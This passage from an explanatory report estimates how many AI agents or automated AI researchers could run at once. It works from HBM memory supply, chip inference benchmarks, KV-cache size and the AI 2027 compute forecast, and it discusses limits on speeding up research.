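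AI researchers would also compete with customers for this capacity. Epoch estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year. The upper figure assumes that every software developer who uses AI daily uses as much as some Apple engineers, who may use up to $300 worth a day. Epoch's figures don't show how much of the demand is for models as large as Kimi, so the gap between supply and demand is very uncertain.

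### The agent population estimate

Epoch made a second estimate in October 2026, starting from memory production. It took projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the memory could equip, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Li and Bye count as one agent a single session that never stops working, on the kind of model that powers coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

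Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models. The range for Claude Fable 5 is 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest of the five models compared.

Li and Bye convert agents to workers by counting hours. An agent that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a worker with a 40-hour week, so 1.9 billion agents supply as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. The conversion does not account for differences in speed or quality of work.

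The DeepSeek figure of 1.9 billion agents agrees well with the AgentX measurements. Earlier price and volume figures imply that makers will ship about 13.6 billion GB of HBM over the three years, enough for 47 million GB300s. Each chip would then run about 40 agents, compared with 48 sessions per B300 in AgentX. The frontier figures imply 0.6 to 3.6 agents per chip, or 2.2 to 12.5 TB/s of rated bandwidth per agent. The 2.7 TB/s in the step-by-step calculation is near the optimistic end of that range.

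The choice of model thus changes the number of AI researchers that could run at once by a factor of 11 to 63, far more than any plausible error in the HBM forecast. The frontier figures are also less certain than the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because outsiders can run that model on their own chips and measure it.

Li and Bye assume that HBM is the bottleneck in chip production, so their result can't be evidence that it is. They also count every chip, including those that companies will use for training, and they note that delays in building data centres could postpone the use of the hardware. If half of the chips were used for inference and one company had 9% of that half, it could run 1.4 to 7.7 million frontier agents at once at the end of 2027.

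Customers might not pay for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if they sold only 20% of the computing power as inference at current prices. If leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company with unsold capacity could use it for its own research, as long as it could still afford the chips.

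### Measuring chips by inference performance

Chips with the same memory can differ greatly in how many agents they serve. The GB300 and AMD's MI355X, for example, differed 4.5-fold on GLM-5.3. Estimates that divide the world's total memory bandwidth by a fixed amount per instance don't account for such differences.

Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips on arithmetic, memory, and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index expresses each chip's performance in GB300 equivalents.

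Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. NVIDIA's move to racks of 72 closely linked chips probably explains part of this gain. That part would not recur every year, because a company can make the move only once.

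The 4.6-fold growth is also faster than the 3.4-fold trend in the Kimi study. The Kimi projection extends long-run trends in bandwidth and arithmetic, while the index covers a single year in which the mix of chips changed a lot.

Sales of AI computing power are growing more slowly than they did in 2023. The amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

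The AA-AgentPerf test from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, directly measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt while meeting targets for speed and waiting time. It does this by replaying recorded coding sessions. Agents per megawatt is a more useful figure than agents per gigabyte of HBM where electricity limits the number of chips.

### Copies of an AI researcher in *AI 2027*

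The best-known estimate for AI researchers is from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes a scenario of very fast AI progress. It projects that a leading company will be able to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Each would think at 500 words per second, 50 times the assumed human speed, and together they would use 6% of the company's computing power.

At four tokens for every three words, the copies would generate about 670 million tokens per second, enough for 16 million instances at 42 tokens per second each. In the step-by-step calculation, if bandwidth grows to 570 million TB/s by the end of 2027, one laboratory could run about 10 million instances on the half of its chips used for inference, or about 1.2 million on 6% of all its chips.

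AI 2027 therefore projects about 13 times as much output from the same share of a company's chips. It assumes large improvements in algorithms and mostly specialised inference chips, and the company in the scenario may also have more than 9% of the world's computing power. Improvements of that size have happened before. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch found that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell about 47% per quarter over three years, or by a factor of 13 per year. But much of that drop came from small models matching older large ones, and a company automating its research would want to run its best model.

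The assumed speed of each copy also affects how much memory is needed. In NVIDIA's limit study, 128 chips with HBM could generate at most 743 tokens per second for a single user of Llama-3-405B with a long text. Running a million copies at nearly that speed would take a very large number of these chips. Specialised chips that keep weights in on-chip memory could be much faster, and their output would depend less on HBM supply.

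### Doubling HBM or halving memory per token

A single GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 illustrates how the number of AI researchers that could run at once changes with memory. The rack has 13.4 TB of HBM and 576 TB/s of bandwidth. The table assumes 128,000-token texts, stored caches, 42 tokens per second and 30% of rated bandwidth, and ignores other delays.

| Change | Instances writing at once |
|---|---|
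| None | 810 |
| Twice as many racks | 1,610 |
| Twice the HBM capacity per chip | 810 |
| Twice the bandwidth per chip | 1,730 |
| Half the cache per token | 1,610 |
| Half the cache per token and half the bytes per weight | 1,730 |
| Twice as many racks and half the cache per token | 3,230 |

Doubling HBM output doubles the number of instances only if the extra stacks go into extra chips or give each chip more bandwidth. Taller stacks add capacity but not bandwidth, so they would not increase the number of instances in this example, where the rack has room for about 2,900 caches but can read only 810 of them fast enough.

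The spare memory can hold the caches of agents that are waiting, for example during an hour-long experiment. If the agents on this rack wait more than about 70% of the time, their caches fill the memory and capacity becomes the limit, unless the operator moves idle caches to ordinary DRAM. When capacity is the limit, extra bandwidth doesn't increase the number of agents, but halving the size of each cache still doubles it.

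Halving memory per token can also take effect sooner than doubling HBM. Once a company has trained a model with a smaller cache, every chip it already owns can run more instances, whereas new HBM has to be manufactured, packaged and installed in data centres. Hardware and software gains multiply, as the last row of the table shows, but only until the chips' arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

### Instances compared with effective researchers

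A company can run many slow instances or a few fast ones. Nexithon Technologies describes results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November 2026. One system generated 31.9 tokens per second per request with 1,536 simultaneous requests, and the same type of system generated 160.9 with five. Making each instance five times as fast reduced the number of instances by a factor of 307 and total output by a factor of 61.

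Fast instances may still be worth the loss when research steps have to be done in order. If each of a project's 100 steps depends on the result of the one before, a thousand slow instances can't finish it sooner than one slow instance could. They would be more useful for testing many separate ideas.

Many of those ideas could be the same, because the instances are copies of one model and tend to start from the same information. Giving them different tasks helps, but someone or something has to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarizes Phil Trammell's argument that this could limit progress even after AI has automated research and companies can run millions of virtual researchers.

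It is unknown how much adding AI researchers would speed up research. If progress rose with the square root of their number, doubling the number would speed up research by only 41%, and a hundred times as many would speed it up tenfold.

AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, often the same kinds that run the researchers themselves. Suppose OpenAI had used 6% of its 1.7 million H100 equivalents to run AI researchers at the end of 2025. If each researcher needed 2.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth, that would have supported about 140,000 of them. If another 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to their experiments, each researcher would have had the equivalent of 5.3 H100s to experiment with. Doubling the number of researchers while keeping the combined share at 50% would have left each with 2.3. More HBM could help with both uses by increasing the total number of chips, but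 a smaller KV cache would mostly help run the researchers and do little for experiments that train models.

The comparison with human researchers also depends on what each instance can do. Epoch AI explains that the case for explosive growth from digital workers depends on AI fully substituting for people, because companies can double the number of chips in a year but nobody can double the human population. In November 2026, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work tasks. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. According to Stewart, October results from Epoch's InnovationEval benchmark showed that AI could not yet automate AI research and development.

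Models can still do valuable parts of research without replacing a whole researcher, and running many instances at once makes some of those parts much faster. For example, a thousand instances can each try a different fix for the same bug, and a test can show which one works. When an expert needs several hours to judge each result, extra instances mainly add to the expert's backlog.
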